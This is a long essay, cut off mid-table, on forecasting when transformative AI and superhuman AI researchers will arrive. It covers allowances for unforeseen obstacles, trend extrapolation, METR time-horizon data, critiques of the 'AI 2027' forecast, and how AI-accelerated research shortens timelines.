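Critics of this kind of list say that people discover new gaps after AI closes the old ones. Ege Erdil argued this in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a March 2025 conversation with his colleague Matthew Barnett. He recalled that the AI researcher Yann LeCun used to ask language models what would happen if someone moved one object that was resting on another. Models got much better at such questions, but the economy did not change as one might expect from AI with human-level common sense.

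Erdil also described a newer puzzle in which a model has to find a password in one of several numbered files. The other files are empty, and the model is told that if a file is empty, all lower-numbered files are empty too. The password must be in the last file, because an empty file after it would contradict the rule. Opening a file costs a dollar, yet the reasoning models of the time opened files at random. For a person, this puzzle is no harder than the ones models had already learned to solve. Erdil concluded that he couldn't use the number of puzzles solved to predict when none would be left.

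Toby Ord made a similar point in a July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. After AI masters a benchmark, there may be one more layer of ability to master, or ten. In Ord's example, calculators took over the numerical work that once filled about half of mathematicians' time, and software later took over much of their algebra. Each time, mathematicians moved on to work that the machines could not do.

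Barnett replied that models keep quickly passing the tests people propose. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models improved from little better than guessing to outscoring the graduate students who set the human standard in about a year. He thought this progress was too fast and too general to have come from patching one weakness at a time.

Both observations are compatible with a long list of gaps that AI is crossing quickly. The criticism shows that the seventh gap should not have a fixed size. If crossing each gap tends to reveal another problem, a path with many gaps needs a larger allowance than a path with few. But we can't use the criticism to predict when new gaps will stop appearing, because a critic could make it just as easily before the last gap as before the first.

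### Adding years or multiplying the forecast

In November 2023, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Erdil debated in a written dialogue, *AI Timelines*, when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

Cotra objected that Kokotajlo's schedule left little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil had the same objection to Cotra's schedule. Kokotajlo suggested that they disagreed about how to allow for delays, since he would add something like three years to an estimate, whereas the others seemed to multiply it. Erdil agreed that he would normally multiply, and thought adding was a poor method unless there was a strong reason specific to the subject.

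| Original forecast | Doubled | With three years added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| 3 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| 20 years | 40 years | 23 years |

For short forecasts, doubling the wait and adding three years give similar results. Kokotajlo said he could easily imagine the endpoint arriving in 2025, and he had doubled the wait to get his median of 2027. Adding three years would have given 2028. For a forecast of 20 years, the two methods differ by 17 years.

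Which one is right depends on where the unlisted obstacles come from. If they turn up throughout the work, twice as much work will have about twice as many, and the forecaster should multiply. If they come from a stage that every path shares, such as turning a working prototype into a dependable product, the delay is about the same however long the earlier work takes, and the forecaster should add. Both can be true at once, so a more general rule is

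corrected forecast = a + b × original forecast

With a at one year and b at 1.5, a forecast of 2 years becomes 4 and a forecast of 20 becomes 31.

Old forecasts could in principle supply both a number of years to add and a multiplier, but only if they range widely in length. The forecasts for Marshall and Meckling's weapon systems were all fairly short, so "add two years" and "multiply by 1.5" describe the delays about equally well. People who quote overruns as ratios are assuming that delays are proportional to the length of the forecast.

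Kokotajlo argued for a small addition because he saw Hofstadter's law as the planning fallacy. He thought it applied to forecasts that imagine a series of steps, as the earliest scenarios tend to do, but not to forecasts that extend a trend. He therefore found it very implausible that he should add 15 years to his median.

Erdil also allowed for the unknown by splitting his forecast into two cases, rather than by adding years or multiplying an estimate. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would say models based on computing power had captured most of what mattered. In that case, his forecast would be close to Cotra's. Otherwise, he saw no other clear path to transformative AI and expected a much longer wait. He thought it plausible that everyone was missing something important, even though any particular thing he could name was unlikely to be it.

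Suppose the model gives a 50% chance of arrival within 13 years, and that the chance falls to 10% if the model is missing something. With equal weight on each case, the overall chance is 30%. The probabilities for the early years all shrink by about the same proportion, and the median moves much later. Erdil's own distribution had a third of its probability more than 75 years away and a fifth more than 175 years away.

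A missed consideration can also turn out to be harmless. Erdil once thought that the computation evolution used was a solid upper limit on what AI would need. He later noticed that the argument overlooked a selection effect, since only planets where evolution produced intelligence have anyone to make the calculation. He worked through the details and found that the correction made no practical difference.

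So far, the evidence has favoured adding less time. Erdil expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, but it took less than two. He also expected the leading AI companies to be earning around $30 billion a year within ten years, and they passed that in less than three. Cotra expected new tests of AI agents to last two to three years before models mastered them, but later wrote that models were on course to do so in 1 to 1.5 years.

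But there were delays too. Cotra said that the products of 2023 were what she had pictured for 2021. Kokotajlo admitted that he had committed the planning fallacy by assuming that some AI company would fully commit to the fastest route. In a scenario he wrote during the debate, superintelligence arrived in the third quarter of 2026, which did not happen. None of this settles the dispute about the endpoint, because even Kokotajlo's four-year forecast runs until late 2027.

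### Unknowns that bring the date forward

The three-year and doubling rules assume surprises cause delay. But a forecaster's list can omit shortcuts as well as obstacles, and some listed obstacles may turn out not to exist. In 2020, Cotra thought AI might need a lot of training on long tasks, which would be very expensive. By 2023, she thought ordinary language-model training plus some tinkering would probably be enough, and she had moved her forecast earlier.

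If unknown obstacles and unknown shortcuts are equally likely, the forecaster should widen the distribution and leave the median where it is. Take a lognormal forecast with a median of 6 years and an 80% interval of 3 to 12. Widening the interval to between 1.5 and 24 years has these effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 6 years | 6 years |
| Mean | 6.9 years | 10.8 years |
| Chance of arrival within two years | 2% | 15% |
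| Chance of a wait longer than 12 years | 10% | 26% |

Widening the range of possible arrival dates to account for unlisted obstacles moves the mean later, because the range has no limit on the late side. It also sharply raises the chance of early arrival. A forecaster who instead added three years to every date would rule out arrival within the next three years, which they don't know enough to do.

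Cotra pointed out that uncertainty is not symmetric for very short forecasts. If the question is whether something will happen within four years, almost any doubt makes "later" more likely, because the date can't move much earlier. When asked why the same wasn't true of twenty-year forecasts, she replied that big, difficult changes across society have happened within twenty years far more often than within four.

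How much time to add also depends on how the forecast was made. If someone imagined each step going smoothly, they left out more obstacles than shortcuts, so their median should move later. Someone who started from experts' cautious guesses may not need to move it. In Forethought's essay, Ord recommends that most people use a broad distribution rather than side with those who expect AI soon or those who expect it late. He told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, though he thought it unlikely.

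### Counting the capabilities that remain

Another approach is to estimate how many major capabilities AI still lacks and how fast it has been gaining them. Barnett counted three gains in about ten years: games such as Go and StarCraft in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s. If three or four capabilities remained, another 10 to 15 years might be enough. His candidates for the missing capabilities included agency (carrying out plans in changing circumstances), handling images and sound as well as text, and robotics.

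Erdil replied that training computation had also grown about a billionfold over those ten years, and that companies could not repeat that increase because they had started with cheap projects and were already spending large sums. Barnett called this a very good point.

Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the automation company Mechanize with Erdil, estimated in an April 2025 interview with Patel that AI had gained roughly one big capability every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude of computation. He thought that only three or four orders of magnitude remained before AI took up a sizeable share of the world's economic output. That is enough for one more capability, perhaps slightly more, but he named three that might still be missing: coherence over long periods, agency, and a full understanding of images and sound.

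Measuring progress in years and measuring it in computation lead to very different dates. Suppose three capabilities are missing. If one arrives every three years, all three take nine years, which gives 2034 when starting from 2025. If each instead requires three orders of magnitude more computation, the three require nine. Suppose computation grows by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year for four years and then slows to 0.3. The first four years provide 3.6 orders of magnitude and the other 5.4 take 18 more years, which gives 2047, close to the 2045 that Erdil gave Patel for the automation of all remote work. The slowdown in this example is invented, but some such slowdown accounts for much of the difference between Erdil's and Barnett's dates.

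The count of capabilities is less reliable than either rate. "Mathematics and reasoning" could be one capability or several, and people tend to group past achievements together while seeing the remaining problems in detail. Splitting three remaining problems into six while leaving past achievements grouped would double the estimated wait, even though the work left is the same. Besiroglu observed that reasoning models look simple now because they build on years of other work. In 2015, anyone trying to build one would have lacked the chips, the trillions of words of training text and the techniques for running a large model cheaply.

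Erdil did not think the list was complete either. He said someone in 2010 could also have claimed that only one or two things were left to figure out. Researchers once called certain problems "AI-complete", meaning solving one would solve the rest, but AI then solved several hard problems without gaining the other abilities. He expected another big capability by the end of the decade and guessed that it probably wouldn't be agency. By April 2026, AI could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time, so agency had improved sooner than his guess suggested, at least on tasks with a clear goal.

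### Estimating the number of surprises from past milestones

Barnett and Besiroglu counted capabilities they could name. A forecaster can use similar reasoning for obstacles that nobody named, by counting the unexpected obstacles at each earlier milestone. This requires a list of expected obstacles written before the work began, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they saw a problem coming. AI forecasters have rarely kept such lists, so the data in this example are invented.

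Suppose researchers met six unlisted obstacles on the way to four past milestones. The simplest estimate for the next milestone is 6 / 4, or 1.5 unlisted obstacles. But four milestones are a small sample, and the true average could be quite different. A Bayesian forecaster therefore starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible average, and updates it with the data.

The gamma distribution is a convenient prior because updating it only takes addition. Gamma(1, 1) has a mean of 1 and carries about as much weight as one surprise observed at one milestone. Adding the six surprises to the first parameter and the four milestones to the second gives Gamma(7, 5). Its mean is 7 / 5, so the forecaster should expect 1.4 unlisted obstacles at the next milestone.

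If the forecaster knew the true average, the number of surprises would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a steady rate. Averaging over all the possible rates in Gamma(7, 5) gives the probability of exactly k surprises:

P(k) = C(k + 6, k) × (5/6)⁷ × (1/6)ᵏ

Here C(k + 6, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from k + 6.

| Unlisted obstacles at the next milestone | Probability |
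|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| One | 33% |
| Two | 22% |
| Three | 11% |
| Four or more | 7% |

If the rate were known to be exactly 1.4, the chance of no surprises would be 25% and the chance of four or more would be 5%. Uncertainty about the rate raises both probabilities, so it widens the forecast in both directions in this model too.

To turn the count into a delay, the forecaster needs to know how long each obstacle takes. If each takes six months and they are solved one after another, the mean delay is 1.4 × 6, or 8.4 months. If people could work on all of them at once, the delay would be six months whenever there was at least one obstacle, for a mean of 4.3 months. The durations matter even more than whether the obstacles are solved in sequence or at once. If six months is only the median, and the durations follow a lognormal distribution as wide as Lifland's, each obstacle takes 14.5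 months on average. The mean delay in sequence then rises to about 20 months, although there is still a 28% chance of no delay.

This model also suggests an answer to the dispute over whether to add a fixed time to forecasts or multiply them. Each milestone adds an average of 8.4 months, so a two-year plan with one milestone grows by 8.4 months and a twenty-year plan with ten grows by seven years. If every forecast has one milestone per two years, this is equivalent to multiplying each forecast by 1.35. If longer forecasts have the same number of milestones, spaced further apart, it is equivalent to adding a fixed time.

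The choice of prior has a modest effect on the estimate. A more pessimistic forecaster who started with Gamma(3, 1), which has a mean of 3, would expect 1.8 surprises instead of 1.4. The assumption that the next milestone will resemble the last four is more doubtful. Surprises may come in clusters when researchers switch to a new method, which would make both zero surprises and at least four surprises more likely than the table shows. The record also leaves out any obstacle that is still holding up the work.

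### Estimating how often the next obstacle will be of a new kind

Some delays surprise a forecaster only because he or she carelessly left them off the list. Chip shortages, for example, may be missing even though they have delayed many projects. Other delays are of a kind nobody has met before, and past projects are a much poorer guide to those. The Good–Turing method estimates how common these new kinds of delay are. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Ecologists have since used it to estimate the probability that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species.

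The forecaster sorts past delays by kind and counts the kinds that have occurred exactly once. If N is the total number of delays and n₁ is the number of kinds seen once, then

chance that the next delay is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

Suppose a company has recorded 20 delays in its AI projects. Six were data shortages, four were chip shortages, three were failed training runs, two were faulty tests, and each of the other five was the only one of its kind. The estimated chance that the next delay will be of a new kind is 5 / 20, or 25%, because five of the 20 delays would each have been new to someone who had seen only the other 19.

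The result depends on how the forecaster sorts the delays. Grouping the five unusual ones together as "other technical problems" would leave no kind that had occurred only once, and the estimate would fall to zero. Treating every delay as unique would raise it to 100%, so it is best to choose the categories before counting. The method also assumes that future delays come from the same mix as past ones, which may not be true if the next milestone needs a different kind of research.

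Even a perfect estimate would measure only how often new kinds of obstacle occur, not how long they last. Suppose that familiar delays last two months on average. If new kinds also average two months, the overall average is two months, but if they average five years, it is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 60, or 16.5 months. The estimate from the company's record of 20 delays would be 25% in both cases.

The forecaster can get some evidence about severity by checking how long each kind of delay lasted the first time it occurred, when nobody knew how to deal with it. This example has only nine such first occurrences, which are too few to show how bad the worst could be. A problem that has stopped a project for years may also still be unsolved, so its full duration can't be recorded yet. In fusion, nobody could have predicted from a company's short delays in building magnets that physicists would take decades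 to understand turbulence in the plasma.

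## Extrapolating trends and allowing for AI that speeds up research

A forecaster who extends a trend may not need a separate allowance for unlisted obstacles, because the trend already includes past delays. Forecasters can test that argument on older technologies with long price records.

### Testing trends on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected the past costs of 53 technologies. They repeatedly picked an earlier date, extrapolated the trend using only data up to that date, and compared the forecast with what happened next. The trends differ greatly. Solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. Nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive over a similar period, and the cost of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years.

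Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock has a permanent effect. If an unexpected problem wipes out a year of progress, the next year starts from that worse position. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that costs return to a fixed trend line after a bad year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

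A forecaster estimates μ from m past yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. New shocks during those τ years add K²τ to the variance of the error. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, and this mistake grows with every year of the forecast, which adds K²τ²/m. Together,

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With five years of data, the typical error is 1.1K one year ahead, 3.2K five years ahead and 10K twenty years ahead. The second term is larger than the first whenever the forecast covers more years than the data. Real errors are somewhat larger because bad years tend to follow bad years, and Farmer and Lafond extended the model to allow for that.

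The same formula gives the uncertainty in a predicted date. Suppose some measure of AI must rise by a known amount, the typical yearly shock is half the yearly progress, and there are five years of data. The typical error is then about 1.3 years for a predicted wait of 4 years and about 4.1 years for a predicted wait of 16 years. The wait could be shorter or longer than predicted, so the allowance in this model widens the range of dates without making the central date later.

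Trends also broke suddenly in some of the 53 records. Farmer and Lafond kept those cases in their tests and concluded that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That supports extrapolating trends, but only for products already on sale. Like the records of finished projects, the sample leaves out technologies that never worked.

Agreement between two trends can also be misleading. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that extend cost over time with forecasts that extend it over cumulative production. When one method underestimated the cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Getting the same date from two related AI trends is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

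### Trends that depend on growing inputs

AI has improved while companies rapidly increased their spending on chips and researchers. Slower growth in computing power could slow this trend even without a new obstacle, as in the comparison of Barnett's and Erdil's dates.

Better software might make up for slower growth in computing power, but past data isn't enough to tell how well. GovAI points out that existing estimates of the returns to software research come from a period when computing power was growing fast. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computation but fairly small ones when they train with little. Some of what looks like software progress may therefore have depended on the growth in computing power, in which case the estimates would be too high for a period of slower growth.

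### Time horizons and the distance to the endpoint

The best-known trend in AI forecasting is the growth of time horizons, which METR measures on software tasks, usually at a 50% success rate. Understanding AI lists these results, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
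| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

METR first estimated that AI time horizons double every seven months, which is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for newer models, or a factor of about 10 a year, but warns that the change could be an artefact.

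The choice between these two rates can move a forecast by well over a year. In 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* judged that AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, and doubted that an AI with this ability could fully automate AI research soon afterwards. AI reached three-hour tasks at that success rate in April 2026. A month of work is about 167 hours, so 5.8 doublings remained. AI would reach month-long tasks in about September 2029 if each doubling took seven months, but around the end of 2027 if each took 3.5 months.

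That doubt is about the gap between the measure and the endpoint. In the "AI 2027" forecast, Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic assumed one and a half months. Their figures differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings, which would take 22 months at the faster rate and 44 at the slower one. No measurement supports either assumption, because nobody has observed a superhuman coder.

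In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At his estimated doubling time of four months, this brought his forecast forward by about six months. He, Lifland and Halstead still considered the time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding.

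METR's tasks, like those in other benchmarks, have clear goals. If AI improves more slowly at deciding which research is worth trying, the trend could continue unchanged while a SAR remains far away. METR also based its task lengths on the times of people who were not top experts working on familiar code. Such experts would have finished faster, so the same tasks would have counted as shorter.

### How the choice of curve can decide the date

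In 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the "AI 2027" forecast, including its second model, which extended the time-horizon trend. In that model, Lifland and Jurkovic gave roughly equal weight to two curves. On the first, the doubling time stayed constant apart from any speedup from AI helping with research. On the second, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Both curves started in 2025 from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, with a first doubling of about 4.5 months.

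On the accelerating curve, d doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^d) / 0.1 months

As d grows, 0.9^d approaches zero, so the total can never exceed 45 months. The curve reaches an infinite time horizon at that point, wherever it started. These are the waits that the two curves give, before allowing for AI's help with research:

| Starting horizon and target | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
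|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to one working month | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 minutes to ten working years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to ten working years | 234 months | 45 months |

The last row is an extreme version of titotal's objection. An AI with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds would be useless, but starting the accelerating curve there delays its endpoint by only eight months. A Reddit user ran the forecasters' full simulation from that starting point and still got a median of 2035. Titotal also objected that the forecasters gave no range for the 10% figure, although few other numbers in the model affected the date as much.

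Titotal also showed that one argument for the accelerating curve supported the opposite conclusion. Lifland and Jurkovic had noted that companies used to wait months before releasing a finished model and now release it much sooner. METR's trend uses release dates, so the shorter wait makes progress look faster than it was. If one model waited seven months and its successor waited one, their release dates are six months closer together than their completion dates.

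Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, dropped that argument and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. He agreed that the exact form of the accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary but defended its general shape. He thought going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks would require fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Even assuming no built-in acceleration, he gave superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, if one accepted the rest of the model. He also preferred estimating an important factor by judgment to omitting it for lack of data.

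Lifland has a point, since a constant doubling time is also an assumption. But a forecaster who chooses the curve by judgment should not present the resulting date as if it came from the data. Later progress hasn't settled which curve is better. Going from 15 minutes to three hours takes 14 months on the accelerating curve and 16 on the constant one. AI was faster than both, taking about a year from the forecast's publication. The gap between the curves grows to three years for a target of ten working years.

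A forecaster can limit this freedom by testing each curve on data not used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering). The test shows which curve has predicted best so far, but it can't distinguish between curves whose predictions have barely begun to differ.

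### Abilities that have no trend yet

Time horizons at least rise from a measurable starting point. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts extrapolating trends for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but objects to it for tasks AI can't yet do at all. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, which didn't include answering general questions, programming, mathematics or creating images. A forecaster who extrapolated from the table would have predicted better versions of the same systems and missed the abilities that made AI important by 2025.

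Erdil finds the same mistake in the economist Daron Acemoglu's well-known estimate of AI's economic effect. Acemoglu started with the roughly 20% of American work, measured by wages, that language models might affect. He assumed that automating it would be profitable in 23% of cases, which leaves 4.6% of work. Productivity gains of about 18% on that share raise total output by only about 0.8%. Erdil considers this estimate reasonable for a slightly better language model, but not for AI ten years later, which will probably do many things that no current model can.

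His alternative starts from the human brain. It performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so 10²⁴ operations should be enough to train an AI with the right algorithm. Companies passed that amount in about 2023, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit Erdil takes from thermodynamics. AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total.

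Erdil assumed that the amount of computation needed to find the algorithm was equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between those totals and 10⁴⁵. He expected cumulative computation to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That would cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 factors of ten, giving a 16–20% chance of success. He halved this to about 10% to allow for mistakes in the model, but considered the result too low because developers can use a worse algorithm and make up for it with more computation.

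The method doesn't depend on what AI can do today, but its answer depends heavily on the upper limit. If developers had used 10³⁰ operations so far and would need at most 10³⁶ instead of 10⁴⁵, the same thousandfold growth would give a 50% chance before any halving. Erdil's objection is more convincing than his replacement method. It shows that extrapolating from current abilities can make a forecaster's dates too late.

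### How AI assistance changes the length of a delay

A research obstacle that would take people a year to overcome takes only six months if AI doubles the speed of all the work involved. But AI usually speeds up only some of it. Amdahl's law, which engineers developed to calculate how much faster a computer becomes when one part improves, gives the overall effect. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific research:

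overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up and S is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose AI makes 80% of research ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, with 20 days for the unchanged work and 8 for the rest, so research as a whole runs about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed five times.

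Reports of huge gains on one task can therefore be true and still be weak evidence of gains on the whole job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now write eight times as much code per day as they once did, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and then became eight times faster, the engineer would finish the whole job only 1.8 times faster.

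The same arithmetic applies to a forecast. Suppose the listed work before a SAR would take three years at the historical pace. At 1.7 times that pace, it takes 1.8 years. If an unlisted obstacle then adds a year that AI can't shorten, such as a year spent building a power station, the total is 2.8 years. If AI could speed up that work by the same factor, the obstacle would add only seven months.

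The greater the speed-up, the larger the fixed year's share of the wait. At ten times the historical pace, the listed work takes under four months, so the fixed year is more than three-quarters of the wait. A forecaster who expects AI to accelerate research should therefore split the allowance into delays that AI can shorten and delays that it can't. Dividing the whole forecast by the speed-up, allowance included, would give a date that is too early.

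### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The best public estimate of how much faster AI research has become is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

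The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 this number has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

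METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not a cause, but thought other factors had contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. AI still can't make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions covered the company's bottlenecks, which someone estimating an allowance would want to know about. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but readers can't verify this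 themselves.

The public data have weaknesses too. Models now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes further improvement hard to measure. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, in which case ordinary progress would look like acceleration. METR compared about one year with the 19 months before it, and Farmer and Lafond's model implies that random shocks can noticeably change the average over periods that short. Mowshowitz adds that sceptics who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old rate, but unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

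Still, METR's own staff did not expect this result, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### From a research speed-up to dates for a SAR

The AI Futures Project needed to know how much of the acceleration AI causes. Lifland and colleagues combined METR's estimate of an acceleration of about two times with its guess that AI causes 80% of it, and got 1.7. One simple way to get 1.7 is to measure acceleration on a logarithmic scale, where 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The same calculation turns METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into 1.2 to 2.4. Even if the 80% were exactly right, three years of work would take between 15 and 29 months at those speeds.

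They then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste (its skill at choosing experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
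| Extend the growing speed-up from each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of software improving itself | During 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation includes uncertainty about its inputs. The index's earlier date assumes that AI made no meaningful contribution to research a year ago, while its later date uses the staff reports. Davidson's date assumes that AI can keep improving itself through better software alone, which is one of the main points in dispute.

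For the last method, Lifland and colleagues ran the group's model many times with different inputs and discarded every simulation in which AI's present effect on research didn't match METR's estimate. In most of the remaining simulations, progress accelerates quickly, because AI must already be good at research to have such a large effect. The predicted dates became later when the researchers also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

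This filtering can only select among the futures the model already contains, so it cannot correct an error in the model itself. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. An observation that surprising may mean the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error and reached no firm conclusion.

Several of their methods also rely on the same evidence, either Anthropic's internal data or METR's estimate. If METR's figure is too high, several of the dates will be too early together, much as the two kinds of cost forecast tended to fail together in the 2017 comparison. The straight-line method also ignores any further acceleration. The staff reports are a particularly doubtful source. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its wording and the difficulty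 people have in judging how much AI helps them.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's estimate to find how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

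AI improves through better software and more training computation. If each normally provides half of the progress and computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software normally provides two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allowed for some uncertainty and used a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally, in the form

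rate of software progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling software progress then requires nine times as much labour, so Cotra's range of 2 to 3 for software progress becomes 4 to 9 for labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she raised her estimate of the present labour multiplier to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The similarity is encouraging, but the staff may be overestimating, and Cotra considers values well above or below 10 plausible.

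The square-root formula allows for a shortage of computing power but sets no limit on the speed-up. A hundred times as much labour would make software progress ten times faster, and ten thousand times as much would make it a hundred times faster. Under Amdahl's law, the speed-up approaches a fixed ceiling. Which formula is more accurate depends on whether better ideas and more careful planning can substitute for experiments.

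### Newman's objection and the limit on experiments

In April 2025 the software entrepreneur Steve Newman argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that "AI 2027" underestimated this kind of limit. "AI 2027" estimated that people working with no help from AI and no extra computing power would need about 19 years to get from a SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher, and another 95 to reach full superintelligence. It compressed this into a short period by assuming that AI would speed up research 25-fold at the first stage, 250-fold at the next and eventually 2,000-fold.

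By Amdahl's law, a 25-fold speed-up is impossible if more than 4% of the work stays at its old speed, and a 2,000-fold speed-up is impossible if more than 0.05% does. Newman listed activities that could easily exceed 0.05%, such as cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety. He also expected AI research to require new activities that nobody could list yet, especially for subjects where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones.

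The forecasters had already replied to a simpler version of this objection. They argued that even if running experiments takes half of a researcher's time and AI can't speed it up, AI could still more than double progress by choosing much better experiments. Newman accepted that this works when progress depends on only two factors multiplied together, but he doubted that it works for dozens of different activities, some of which no amount of good judgment can replace.

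In the discussion that followed, Newman conceded that his use of Amdahl's law rested largely on a misunderstanding. He had pictured a SAR that excelled at some research tasks while people slowly did the rest. The forecasters meant an AI that could do everything researchers at an AI company do, so by definition it would not have to wait for people to do any of the tasks. This answers the objection to the speed-up, but it means that the tasks hardest to automate must be automated before a SAR can exist. Newman continued to question how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check.

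Progress since then weakly supports the forecasters. They expected AI to make research 1.05 to 1.6 times as fast at the milestone before a superhuman coder, and the current estimate is already 1.7. But AI could achieve that speed-up by doing 41% of research almost instantly and leaving the other 59% no faster, so we can't tell from this estimate whether the last few percent will be hard to automate. Newman suggested a better test, which is to track how many different research activities AI speeds up and whether they need less human supervision over time.

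A SAR that does every human task would have to wait for computers to finish its experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a shortage of data, or of the computing power to train each new model, could hold back progress. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed their model to include the training needed before a new AI can benefit from better software, which made very fast acceleration less likely.

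The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is low, extra labour adds little without more computing power. The table gives the speed-up when computing power stays fixed and both inputs start with equal importance.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
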